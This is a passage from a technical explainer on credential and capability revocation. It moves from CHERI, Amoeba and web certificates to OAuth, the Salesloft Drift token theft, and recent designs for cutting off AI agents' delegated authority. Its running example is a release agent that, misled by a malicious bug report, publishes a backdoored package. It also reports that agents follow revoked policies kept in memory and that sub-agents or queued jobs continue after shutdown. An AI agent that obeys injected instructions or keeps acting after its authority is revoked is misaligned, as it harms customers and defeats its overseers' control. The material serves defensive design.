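CHERIvoke introduced this batching and estimated an average slowdown of under 5 per cent if programs could use a quarter more heap memory. Cornucopia built the sweep into a working operating system and ran most of it while the program continued. The average slowdown measured on a standard set of test programs was less than 2 per cent, and the worst was 8.9 per cent. Cornucopia still had to halt the program for part of each sweep. Cornucopia Reloaded nearly removed those pauses by having the processor raise a fault whenever a program loads a capability from a page that the sweep hasn't reached.

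These overheads are modest, but the old pointer keeps working until the sweep ends. It can't reach new data, because the allocator hasn't yet reused the memory, but it can still read or change what the program left there. Sweeping every time memory is freed would close this gap, but *FRESCO* (2026) calls the overhead prohibitive. *PICASSO* (2026), which describes sweeping as the most contested aspect of CHERI, proposes "colored" capabilities instead. Each one is tied to the allocation it came from, and the system can invalidate that allocation without first finding the pointers. This restores a little of the indirection that CHERI's designers had avoided.

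### Comparing the designs

Cohen and Jefferson listed questions to ask about any kind of revocation, including whether it takes effect immediately, whether it can target a single user and whether the owner can reverse it. The table adds the question of whether revocation also reaches people who received the capability from its first recipient.

| Design | When it takes effect | Whom it cuts off | Reaches later recipients? | Reversible? | Who may revoke |
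|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarder pair | at the next message | users of one forwarder | yes | yes, if R can be reconnected | whoever holds R |
| Hydra alias | after any protected procedure finishes | users of one alias | yes | yes | holder of the alias with the special right |
| KeyKOS and EROS version numbers | at once | everyone with access to the object | yes | no, the owner must issue new capabilities | whoever controls the storage |
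| seL4 derivation tree | when the revoke operation finishes | all descendants of one capability | yes | no, someone must grant access again | holder of the ancestor |
| CHERI sweep | when the next sweep ends | every pointer to the freed memory | yes | no | the allocator, through the sweep |

Selective revocation has a drawback when the holder is compromised. If Alice cuts Bob's forwarder, she closes only that route to Carol, and Bob may have another from a program Alice doesn't know about. Raising Carol's version number closes every route, but it also interrupts every honest program that depends on her. An owner can rely on cutting the forwarder if she is sure that only Bob is compromised and knows how he got his access. Otherwise, she may have to raise the version number and accept the interruption.

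It also matters who can revoke access. R is itself a capability, so Alice can hand it to a program that watches Bob for odd behaviour. In Redell's commercial example, an owner lets a collection agency cut off a tenant who doesn't pay, and can take that power back if the owner and tenant later agree on new terms. Redell's design with a tree of capabilities omits this to keep the system simpler. The power to revoke also needs protecting from the compromised program itself. In the simplest scheme Redell considered, all capabilities for an object are revoked together, so Bob could cut off everyone else.

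### What revocation can't undo

According to Redell, if Alice gives Bob a copy of a capability for a file and then revokes write permission, the capabilities should ideally end up as they would have if she had removed that permission before making the copy. But revocation doesn't undo any changes Bob has already made to the file.

An owner also cannot take back information that someone has already read. Cohen and Jefferson write that Hydra "only revokes access, not information", and give the example of a user who has already sent a confidential file to a printer. If the release agent has copied the customer records to a stranger, the stranger will still have them after the agent loses access to the build server. The backdoored version 4.2 of the package will also keep running on customers' machines until someone removes it.

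## How is a credential withdrawn across a network?

On a single machine, every use of a capability goes through the kernel, so the kernel can refuse the next use. The release agent's company and the package registry have no shared kernel. Copies of the agent's token may be in a log file, a backup or a stranger's laptop, where neither can search for them. The company can only change how the registry treats the token when someone presents it, and notice of that change has to reach the registry over the network.

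A network failure can stop a revocation from reaching the services that need it. Suppose the registry loses contact with the authorization server at noon, and someone presents the agent's token at one o'clock. If the company revoked the token at half past twelve, the registry has the same information as if the company had done nothing, so it must give the same answer in both cases. Accepting the token lets a revoked credential work in the first case, and refusing it stops an honest agent from publishing in the second. Better cryptography doesn't help, because the problem is a missing message. The registry can limit how old its information may be. With a limit of four hours, a revoked token works for up to four hours after revocation, and honest agents lose access in any outage that lasts longer.

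### Changing the secret number

Withdrawing a credential is easiest when the machine that keeps an object also checks requests for it. This is the case in Amoeba, a distributed operating system that Andrew Tanenbaum's group in Amsterdam developed in the 1980s. An Amoeba capability is a string of bits that identifies a server and an object, lists the permitted operations and ends with a 48-bit check number. The server keeps a secret random number for each object, and the owner's capability uses that number as its check number. To make the check number for a narrower capability, the server combines the secret number with the list of permitted operations and applies a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a request arrives, the server repeats the calculation and compares the result with the check number in the capability. A random guess at the check number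 has about one chance in 281 trillion of being right.

To revoke access, the owner has the server pick a new secret number for the object. Every existing capability for the object then fails the comparison, wherever its copies are. As with the version numbers in EROS, honest holders also need new capabilities.

This takes a lot of work for disks that attach directly to a network, which clients read and write without going through a file server. A separate metadata server issues capabilities, and the disk checks them with a secret key it shares with that server. The disk stores blocks rather than files, so changing the permissions of one 512-megabyte file could require a million new version numbers. A 2003 design instead gives each capability an identification number, and the disk keeps one bit per number to show whether the capability has been revoked. The bits for about half a million capabilities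 fit in 64 kilobytes.

The disk can't safely clear a revoked capability's bit, because somebody may have kept the capability, so the numbers eventually run out. Changing the shared key would void every capability and free the numbers, but every client would then request new capabilities from the metadata server at once. The design avoids this by dividing the capabilities into 64 groups, each with a counter and 8,128 bits. The disk accepts a capability only if its counter matches the group's and its bit is clear. To reuse a group's numbers, the disk raises that group's counter and clears its bits, and only clients holding capabilities from that group need new ones.

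### Lists and status checks on the web

Web browsers have to check credentials issued by distant organisations. A website identifies itself with a certificate, in which a certificate authority, such as Let's Encrypt, confirms that a public key belongs to a domain name. The site keeps the matching private key, and a thief who copies it can impersonate the site to any browser that still accepts the certificate.

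The older method is a certificate revocation list, a signed list of cancelled certificates that browsers can download. *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) notes that an updated list can take days to appear, so a browser may have outdated information. A proposal from the CA/Browser Forum (2023), a body of certificate authorities and browser makers, would require an authority to publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation.

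With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser instead asks the authority's server about one certificate and gets the reply "good", "revoked" or "unknown". If the server can't be reached, most browsers go ahead with the connection, according to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025). This policy, called soft-fail, is weak against a thief with a stolen private key, who usually needs to sit between the visitor and the real site and can often block the status request from there. The alternative, hard-fail, would make every website depend on its authority's status server.

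Status checks also delayed new connections by 100 milliseconds at the median, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), an announcement of the system that replaced them in Firefox. They revealed which site someone was about to visit to the authority, and usually to anyone watching the network, because most requests were unencrypted. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason Let's Encrypt switched off its status service on 6 August 2025. At its peak earlier that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month.

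Online status checking is disappearing from the web. The Forum's rules made it optional for certificate authorities from 15 March 2024, according to Entrust's *Short Lived Certificates Finally Approved* (2023). Chrome generally makes no online checks, as Chromium explains in its notes for certificate authorities. Mozilla chose to drop them in Firefox 142 for domain-validated certificates, which confirm only control of a domain name.

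Both browsers now rely mainly on lists that their makers send out. Firefox's system, CRLite, compresses all the revocations of certificates that appear in public logs. Each copy of Firefox updates its list every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day, whereas the authorities' full lists total 300 megabytes. CRLite reached Android phones with Firefox 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025).

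Chrome's lists are mainly for emergencies and cover about 35,000 of the four million revocations. Mozilla argues that nobody can reliably pick out the emergencies, because about half of all revocations come without a stated reason and some owners probably prefer not to disclose a theft. Mozilla is promoting its own product, but the argument is a good one, because a short list protects people only if whoever compiles it can tell which revocations matter.

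Even Firefox can take days to block a stolen certificate. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) discusses a long-standing rule that gives an authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate in some circumstances. The authority may take another 24 hours to publish its list of revoked certificates, and Firefox may take 12 more to fetch its update. That adds up to 60 hours, plus the time Mozilla needs to process the lists.

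### Letting credentials expire

Expiry works without any message. The browser compares the date in the certificate with its own clock and refuses the certificate once that date has passed. With a revocation list, the browser keeps accepting a revoked certificate until it receives a list that includes it.

The 2025 ballot gave this as one reason to shorten certificate lifetimes, describing validity periods and their enforcement as "incredibly reliable" compared with status services. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for it and none against, with five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. DigiCert's *TLS SSL Certificate Validity* lists the steps:

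| Date of issue | Longest permitted lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Let's Encrypt issues most of its certificates for 90 days and will reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. In January 2026 it also made 160-hour certificates, which last just under a week, generally available. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, presents them as a response to unreliable revocation, which leaves many browsers exposed to a stolen key until the certificate expires. The Forum's rules don't require authorities to revoke certificates this short-lived.

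When credentials are short-lived, the authority has to be available for renewal rather than for revocation checks. A two-day outage at the authority will hardly affect a site that renews its 90-day certificate a month early, but a release agent with five-minute tokens has to stop work within five minutes if the authorization server fails. Let's Encrypt keeps its 160-hour certificates optional because many site owners haven't fully automated renewal.

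### Cancelling an access token

An application that uses OAuth often receives two tokens. It presents a short-lived access token to services such as the registry, and exchanges a longer-lived refresh token with the authorization server for new access tokens. Under the OAuth revocation standard, RFC 7009, the application can send either token to the authorization server for cancellation. If the application cancels the refresh token, a server that supports cancelling access tokens should also cancel those that came from the same approval.

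This procedure is designed for an honest application, such as one whose user has just logged out. The company can't count on a compromised release agent to submit its own tokens for revocation, so it needs another way to revoke them, such as the authorization server's administration page.

Cancelling a token there may have no immediate effect at the registry. The checks that Bertocci describes need only the token, a clock and the issuer's public key, so a registry that relies on them will accept a cancelled access token until it expires. With introspection, defined in RFC 7662, the registry queries the authorization server to find out whether the token is still active. If it does this for every request, a cancelled token fails the next time it is used, but each request takes longer and the registry depends on the authorization server being available. The registry can save time by reusing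 an answer for ten minutes, for example, but a cancelled token may then keep working for up to that long.

### Sending notice of a revocation

The issuer can also notify the registry without waiting for a query. Nagaratnam (1998) describes an early version in a design for delegation between distributed programs. When a server first receives a revocable delegation, it checks with the grantor's server, then registers to be notified if the delegation is later revoked. It doesn't register for delegations that are good for only one request. Where speed matters more, the grantor can make a delegation non-revocable, and the server then neither checks nor registers.

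The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives online services a common way to exchange signed notices. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines notices about access already in progress. For example, one service can report that it has ended a session, that a user has changed a password or that a device no longer meets security requirements. The receiving service decides how to respond.

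A pushed notice can take effect long before a token expires, but if the notice is lost, the registry will keep accepting the token. The sender can repeat the notice until the registry acknowledges it, and the registry can request a test notice to check the connection. If the test fails, the registry faces the same choice as the one that lost contact at noon.

UCAN, a token format designed to work offline, favours availability. Its revocation specification rules out "fail-safe" approaches, which refuse access when they can't confirm that a credential is still valid. The forwarders that Miller and colleagues describe are fail-safe when they run across a network, because a request that can't reach the forwarder never reaches the resource.

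To revoke a UCAN delegation, someone who granted the access, directly or further up the chain, sends a signed message identifying it. Nobody can retract the message, so anyone who sends one by mistake has to issue a new delegation. Because revocations are permanent, machines can pass them to one another in any order. A machine can store a revocation before the delegation it cancels arrives, and delete it once the delegation has expired. An attacker could try to fill a machine's storage with pointless revocations, so the machine may demand proof that the sender belongs to the relevant chain.

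If only one machine controls the resource, as the registry does here, the owner can send the revocation directly to that machine and wait for confirmation. UCAN's designers still prefer expiry and narrow grants, and call revocation the last line of defence. Revoking a UCAN delegation, like cutting a forwarder, leaves any other valid delegation chain usable.

### How long does a compromised credential keep working?

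The exposure window depends on whether the attacker can renew the credential. Let D be the time between the compromise and the owner's decision to revoke, and let P be the time the revocation then takes to reach every server that accepts the credential.

Suppose a thief copies the release agent's access token but can't renew it. If the token has a remaining lifetime L, the window W is at most

W = min(L, D + P)

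The thief loses access when the token expires or the revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. Even if nobody notices the theft, the thief can't use the token for longer than its lifetime, L. If the agent's tokens last an hour and the thief copies one that is 20 minutes old, the thief has at most 40 minutes to use it.

It is different if an attacker controls the agent's machine, or if the agent is following instructions from a malicious bug report. The agent still renews its tokens as usual. Each new token arrives before the old one expires, so expiry doesn't end the access. This continues through the whole of D, until the owner blocks further renewals and revokes the current token. If that token has a remaining lifetime R, it works until it expires or the revocation arrives:

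W = D + min(R, P)

The owner has to cancel both the access token and the refresh token. Cancelling only the access token achieves little if the agent can use its refresh token to get another one a minute later.

The table gives the longest possible window if the company acts nine days after the compromise and each token is brand new either when the thief copies it or when the company acts.

| Token lifetime | Time for revocation to reach the registry | Copied token, no renewal | Compromised agent that can renew |
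|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | never | 30 days | 39 days |
| 30 days | 5 minutes | 9 days 5 minutes | 9 days 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | never | 1 hour | 9 days 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 9 days 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | never | 5 minutes | 9 days 5 minutes |

Without revocation, cutting the token lifetime from 30 days to an hour shortens the thief's window by a factor of 720. If revocation doesn't work, the same cut shortens the compromised agent's window by up to 30 days, but only because the last token expires sooner once the company has acted. Cutting the lifetime again to five minutes removes at most 55 minutes from a window of more than nine days. If revocation already takes five minutes, neither cut shortens the agent's window. The company can get below nine days only by noticing the compromise sooner.

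Renewal could offer more protection if it included a test that a compromised holder would fail. Let's Encrypt currently lets a site owner reuse proof of control over a domain for 30 days when requesting certificates, and will cut this to seven hours by 2028, according to its *From 90 to 45*. More frequent checks help against someone who once controlled a domain and no longer does. An attacker who controls the website's server can still pass them, just as a misled release agent can request a new token with its own refresh token. An engineer could approve every renewal, but one-hour tokens would require 24 approvals a day.

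Even a very short window may be enough for an attacker, because the release agent can upload a package with a back door in seconds.

### If someone steals the issuer's key

Revoking individual tokens works only if the issuer can identify them. A thief who has the authorization server's private signing key can create new tokens with any name, scope and expiry date, and their signatures will be genuine. The server has no record of these tokens, so its operator can't list them for revocation in advance. Neither cancelling the ones it discovers nor shortening token lifetimes stops the thief, who can keep signing new tokens.

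Introspection can catch the forgeries if the authorization server looks up each token in its records, where a forged token won't appear. It fails if the server only checks the signature and a list of cancelled tokens. A certificate status server that replies "good" for anything missing from its revocation list has the same flaw.

Where servers check signatures themselves, each one must remove the public key that matches the issuer's stolen signing key from its trusted set. Every token signed with the stolen key then fails, including legitimate ones, so the release agent and all the issuer's other clients need new tokens signed with a new key. Servers often cache the issuer's public keys, so forged tokens may still work on a server until it refreshes its cache. This delay is the propagation delay P for the issuer's key.

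Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* cites DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, as an example of malicious issuance. Attackers broke into its systems in 2011 and issued fraudulent certificates, and browser makers eventually stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. Withdrawing trust from an authority can disrupt many websites. Most website certificates come from intermediate authorities, which sit between the root authorities that browsers trust and the websites. Replacing a single compromised intermediate could require revoking tens or hundreds of millions of certificates, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward Together*. Intermediates are often valid for a decade or more, so waiting for one to expire is rarely practical.

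### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. According to the investigation findings in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting service GitHub between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens.

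Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe what Google's investigators found. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of hundreds of victims, published a timed log of the intruder's actions in its own Salesforce account. The main events, with times in UTC, were:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known theft of Salesforce data |
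| 9 August | The intruder uses Drift Email tokens to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 12 August, 22:14 | The intruder first logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | The intruder exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
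| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of the Drift Email tokens and reports revoking them |

The stolen credential gave the intruder access to Cloudflare's records for more than a week. Before exporting any data, the intruder mostly did reconnaissance, including counting records and looking up request limits. The export took three minutes and 22 seconds and finished three days before the revocation. Revoking the credential at any point in the four and a half days between the first login and the export could have saved this data, but faster propagation on 20 August could not.

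One-hour access tokens might not have helped much either, because the intruder may also have had refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds. Restricting where the tokens worked looks more promising. Salesloft told partners that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of internet addresses, while the intruder used others, including rented cloud servers and the Tor anonymity network. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from the known addresses, those logins would have failed, although an intruder inside Drift's own cloud might have found a way to send requests from a known address.

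Revocation also covered only the tokens that the companies had identified as compromised. On 20 August, Salesloft said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google reported revoking the Drift Email tokens eight days later, 19 days after the intruder had used them. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft asked customers in its first notice to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't disclose the token theft. Cloudflare had no indication at the time that the notice might concern its data.

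It also mattered who could cancel each credential. Salesloft invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens by changing the client keys it managed centrally. Some customers had instead connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long strings that work much like passwords. Salesloft couldn't cancel those keys, so customers had to cancel them themselves at each service.

Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them between 26 and 29 August, nine to twelve days after the theft, and found no suspicious activity involving them. Revoking Drift's access on 20 August had not disabled these tokens.

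## What happens to authority already passed on and work already started?

Revoking the release agent's tokens stops it from making new requests. But the agent may already have delegated some of its authority to other agents, which hold credentials of their own. It may also have started jobs at other companies, and those jobs can finish without its tokens.

### One recipient with two grantors

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how System R, an IBM research database, handled delegation. Whoever creates a table holds every right to it and can grant rights to other users, with or without the option to grant them further. The grants form a graph that starts from the creator. Under cascading revocation, revoking a grant should leave the system as if that grant had never been made, so the rights the recipient passed on under it are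 revoked too, as in Redell's tree of capabilities.

Revocation gets harder when a recipient has two grantors. Suppose the company's release agent and support agent both let a third agent, the log reader, search a table of error logs. The log reader then gives access to a fourth agent, the summariser.

```
company → release agent → log reader → summariser
company → support agent → log reader
```

If the release agent withdraws its grant, the log reader and summariser should keep their access, because the support agent's grant still authorises it. Removing all access derived from the withdrawn grant would cut off both.

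An agent should keep a right only if a chain of remaining grants still leads back to the table's creator. Checking only that the agent has another grant can leave too much access in place. If the summariser had granted the right back to the log reader, each would keep its access through the other's grant, even after everyone else had withdrawn their grants.

Griffiths and Wade perform this test without tracing the chains, by recording when each grant was made. In their example, A, B and C each give X some rights to a table, and X gives all three rights to Y:

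| Grant | Read | Insert | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to X | time 15 | time 15 | none |
| B to X | time 20 | none | time 20 |
| X to Y | time 25 | time 25 | time 25 |
| C to X | time 30 | none | time 30 |

At time 35, B revokes its grants. X still has all three rights, from A and C. Y loses the right to delete, because X passed it on at time 25 and X's remaining right to delete dates from time 30. Y can still read and insert, because A had given X those rights at time 15. The database then applies the same check to any grants Y has made, and so on down the chain. This also removes rights that two users have granted each other in a circle.

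If one user granted the same right to another twice, System R kept only the earlier time. Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, showed that users could then lose rights they should have kept. Suppose B receives a right from A at time 10 and grants it to C at time 20, then receives it again from D at time 30 and grants it to C again at time 40. If A now revokes its grant, B's right dates from time 30. The database has recorded only B's grant to C at time 20, so it removes C's access, even though the grant at time 40 would have been valid without A's grant to B. Keeping only the later time would cause a different error, because any grant C had made at time 25 would then seem to come before C's own right. Fagin corrected the mechanism by recording both grants.

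Purdue University's 2005 lecture slides, *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, describe the grant and revoke mechanism as essentially unchanged in the databases of the time.

Griffiths and Wade saw a drawback in letting the second grantor's support count. The release agent may have given the log reader access specifically to serve the summariser, and may expect that withdrawing the grant will end the summariser's access. But the summariser keeps its access if the support agent's grant came before the log reader passed the right on. The release agent can't predict this because it can't see the log reader's other grants. Griffiths and Wade therefore proposed labelling grants so that a grantor can choose to keep control over later recipients.

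### Withdrawing one delegation among many agents

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, apply the independent-path rule to AI agents that work across several organisations. Let G be the graph of delegations and e the one that somebody withdraws. The agents that should lose access are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by at least one chain of valid delegations. The backslash subtracts the second set from the first. In the log reader's case, T is empty because both sets contain the same agents.

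The calculation has to treat simultaneous withdrawals together. If the release agent and the support agent both withdraw, the log reader and summariser should lose access. A system that worked out each withdrawal separately and combined the results would revoke no one's access, because each withdrawal alone leaves the other path open. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on almost 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases.

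Revocation can also go wrong when delegations cross organisational boundaries. Suppose the log reader has only one grantor and the summariser runs on a contractor's system. If the company traces delegations only through its own records, it will revoke the log reader's authority but miss the summariser's.

The contractor also needs to check a revocation without seeing the company's whole graph, so VERA supplies signed evidence. For each agent that keeps access, the evidence includes a surviving chain of delegations. For each agent that loses access, it includes the full list of delegations the agent had accepted, signed by the agent's operator so that nobody can hide a surviving one. A signed roster ensures that no agent is missing from both groups. Checking the evidence for 2,000 agents took a little under half a second.

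Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. In all 320 withdrawals where the affected agent had another grantor, VERA preserved the agent's access, while removing the whole subtree cut it off. These results follow from the definitions, and the repeated runs aren't independent, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as intended. A more informative result is that 13 of the 25 combinations contained an agent with several grantors, although the team had set up the workflows itself. Of 47 workflow graphs extracted from open-source applications, 31 had a step with more than one parent.

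As with cutting a single forwarder, withdrawing one delegation isn't enough if the log reader is compromised, and the owner has to revoke all the log reader's access. VERA's rule also assumes that one grantor's approval is enough. An agent that needs two grantors' approval should lose access when either withdraws, which requires a different calculation.

### Keeping a record of grants

To work out who should lose access, a system needs to know who granted what, as well as who has access now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why with two cases. In both, an organisation authorises Agent 1, which authorises Agent 2 to export some data. In the second case, the organisation has also authorised Agent 2 directly. The same agents have access in both cases, but when the organisation revokes Agent 1's access, Agent 2 must lose its access in the first case and keep it in the second.

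Choi and colleagues prove how many bits a system must store to make every such decision correctly. With N agents and a single right, it needs about N bits without revocation and about N² with it. For 100 agents, revocation raises the requirement from about 100 bits to about 10,000, or little more than a kilobyte. A database can store this easily, but a language model working from a short summary of past events may lack the relevant details.

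The benchmark uses pairs of histories with the same current access, the same later revocation and the same question, but opposite correct answers. A model scores on a pair only if it answers both correctly. Four models with publicly available weights got between zero and two of 16 pairs right when they had only a 256-token extract of events (less than a page of text). They got 15 or 16 right when they also received a trusted decision to allow or deny the request, but that decision supplies the answer, so the result shows only that the models can use a correct decision. In further tests, models wrote invalid records of the grants and sometimes answered wrongly from valid ones. A company would do better to have ordinary software keep the record and make the decision.

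An agent's memory can also preserve instructions that the agent's owner has withdrawn. Many memory systems mark outdated facts as invalid but don't delete them. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five such systems by storing a revoked policy and its replacement in each, and found that none enforced the revocation by default. The systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement when retrieving them, which led agents to take the unsafe action. The release agent could therefore keep following a cancelled release policy even if all its credentials were up to date.

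### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Even if the record of grants is perfect, a revocation still has to take effect wherever the affected agents are working. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that starts 50 sub-agents, each with a one-hour token. When the operator sees that the coding agent is introducing security flaws and shuts it down, the sub-agents can keep changing and deploying code until their tokens expire.

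Deochake's design makes each sub-agent depend on regular signs of life from its parent:

1. The parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. The message identifies the current time period.
2. When a sub-agent contacts a server, it sends a recent heartbeat along with its own signature on a random number chosen by the server.
3. The server checks both signatures, using a copy of the parent's public key that it stored earlier. It refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old by its own clock.

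Stopping the parent ends the sub-agents' access without a revocation message to them or the server. Access ends within W + Δ + ε, where W is the maximum heartbeat age the server accepts, Δ is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the possible clock error. With the recommended ten-second interval, Deochake puts the worst case at 40 seconds. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all lost access within the calculated limit. The extra checks made tool calls 0.71 per cent slower. Deochake also reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but this compares 40 seconds with the lifetime of an hour-long token. The advantage over five-minute tokens would be much smaller.

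A compromised parent keeps sending heartbeats until somebody stops it, so heartbeats don't speed up discovery of the compromise. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can make new heartbeats after the parent has stopped. Deochake recommends keeping that key in secure hardware. If a network fault blocks the heartbeats, honest sub-agents lose access too.

The design also assumes that each agent has one parent, so the log reader, which has two grantors, doesn't fit unless each gives it a separate credential. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) raises the further difficulty that an agent may have a modified successor, several copies and an older version that its owner can restore. Records of delegations between agents, such as VERA's, don't by themselves determine how these should share the original agent's authority.

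### Temporary rights that outlast their purpose

An agent may hold rights it no longer needs, even when nobody wants to stop it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools. PORTICO follows a contract, written before the task starts, that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later and when each temporary right ends.

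In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and then carry the change into a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, PORTICO finds the file in the contract and issues temporary handles for reading and writing it. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handles, and any attempt to reuse them fails. The agent can't keep its access by claiming that it is still working. Regaining access requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the start of another phase.

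Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them. The comparison version allowed all ten attempts to reread a file after the right should have ended and all six scripted attempts to write with an old handle, while PORTICO allowed none of them. As with VERA, the design makes these results almost certain.

The loss in completed work is less predictable. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents finished 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed list of permitted tools. In further runs on real software projects, they finished 31 of 42 under PORTICO and all 42 when rights lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a right too early or provided no way to renew it, and sometimes the model didn't ask for it again. Least privilege was difficult for tcpdump because somebody had to predict what the program would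 need, and here somebody also has to predict when each need will end.

PORTICO checks a handle before each call. The right can end while a call that passed this check is still running, so the monitor has to check again just before the call takes effect. Santos-Grueiro's tests handled one request at a time, so they didn't cover this case.

### Jobs that outlive the agent

Suppose the release agent uploads version 4.2 in the evening without publishing it, and the registry reserves the version number. The agent also queues a message telling a separate publishing program to release the package at midnight. At eleven, the company discovers that the agent is compromised. It cancels the task, gets a confirmation, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit. At midnight, the publishing program still reads the message and releases the package.

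In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use a similar example, with a queued message and a reservation, to explain why these signs of success aren't enough. They note that two common agent standards, the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and A2A for communication between agents, treat cancellation as a request. A confirmation means the other system has accepted the request or tried to carry it out, but the underlying work may continue.

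Shutting down the publishing program would stop the release, but the program may also be working for the support team under a separate approval. If it keeps running without further checks, the release agent's job could continue under the support team's authority. Zhu and Wang's protocol is meant to end everything that depends on one original approval, called a root, while preserving independently approved work.

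The first step is the root cut. Each root has a version number, as objects do in EROS. The company permanently records that the old version has ended, and after that nobody can use it to issue or extend authority. At the same moment, the company freezes the list of providers to check and the list of messages they had already sent each other under that version.

The cut alone doesn't stop the midnight release, because the queue accepted the message earlier. Each provider therefore has to install a fence, a point in its own log after which it refuses any action that relies on the old version. If the registry installs its fence at half past eleven, it refuses the midnight release. An action the registry accepted at quarter past eleven stands, even though it came after the cut, and the registry has to issue a signed receipt for it. Each provider compares an action only with its own fence, so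 the providers' clocks don't have to agree.

Messages between providers need separate accounting. The queue could correctly report no outstanding jobs just after sending a message, and the publishing program could do the same just before receiving it, so neither report would include the message in transit. Zhu and Wang give every message a unique identifier and require a record of whether the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it or it passed an enforced deadline. If the recipient accepted it, the resulting job must also appear in the accounts. Counting messages wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate could cancel out.

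A job can continue after one approval ends if another is enough on its own. For example, if a job needs approval from either the release team or the support team and the release team's approval ends, the system can move the job to the support team's current approval and record the switch. It must not change or widen that approval in the process. If the job needs both approvals, it can't continue after either one ends.

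### Deciding whether the work has stopped

After collecting the evidence, the protocol gives one of three outcomes. "Quiescent" means that every provider on the list has installed its fence, every affected job and message is accounted for, and the old approval can't cause any new protected action. "Not quiescent" means there is evidence that something is still active, such as an open job or an undelivered message. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout never changes either of the last two outcomes to "quiescent".

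A quiescent result covers only the providers on the list and, like any revocation, doesn't undo what happened before it took effect.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, and all 17 gave the expected outcome. In the most useful comparison, a worker process scheduled an action before anyone intervened:

| Intervention | Runs | What happened to the scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | took effect in both |
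| Root cut without a fence | 1 | took effect |
| Root cut and fence | 2 | refused in both |

The fence also held after a restart and when a process with an outdated copy of the records tried to act. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected 44 records of test runs into which Zhu and Wang had introduced errors. They had recalculated the checksums so that the checker had to detect the errors from the content.

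Zhu and Wang's test suite is very small, and they built all of it, including the protocol software, the cases and the checker's expected answers. The tests used no real queue, registry or cloud service, and the "actions" were entries in a local record. The tests show that the program follows its design in 17 situations. Their mathematical proof covers far more situations, but it assumes that the list of providers is complete and that each one enforces its fence and reports accurately. A company would have to establish this separately for every provider it uses.

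Some providers can't meet these conditions. If a provider has no way to query unfinished jobs, no fence, no reliable expiry and no final receipt, the company sees the same evidence whether the provider has nothing left to do or is holding a job that will run tomorrow. No analysis of that evidence can reliably tell the two situations apart, so Zhu and Wang's protocol returns "indeterminate" unless it already has evidence that something is active.

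Waiting doesn't help, because a job that hasn't run after a week may still run after a month. The company could send all future requests to such a provider through its own gateway and install a fence there. The fence would stop new requests, but not a job the provider had already accepted and could finish by itself.

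## What if no one knows which holder is compromised?

To revoke the right credential, someone has to decide whether the compromised holder is the release agent, the build server or an employee's laptop. A company that can't tell which holder is compromised, or whether any is, can still require several holders to agree before anything important happens. The number of holders it needs depends on what a compromised holder can do to the others.

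### Three generals and a traitor

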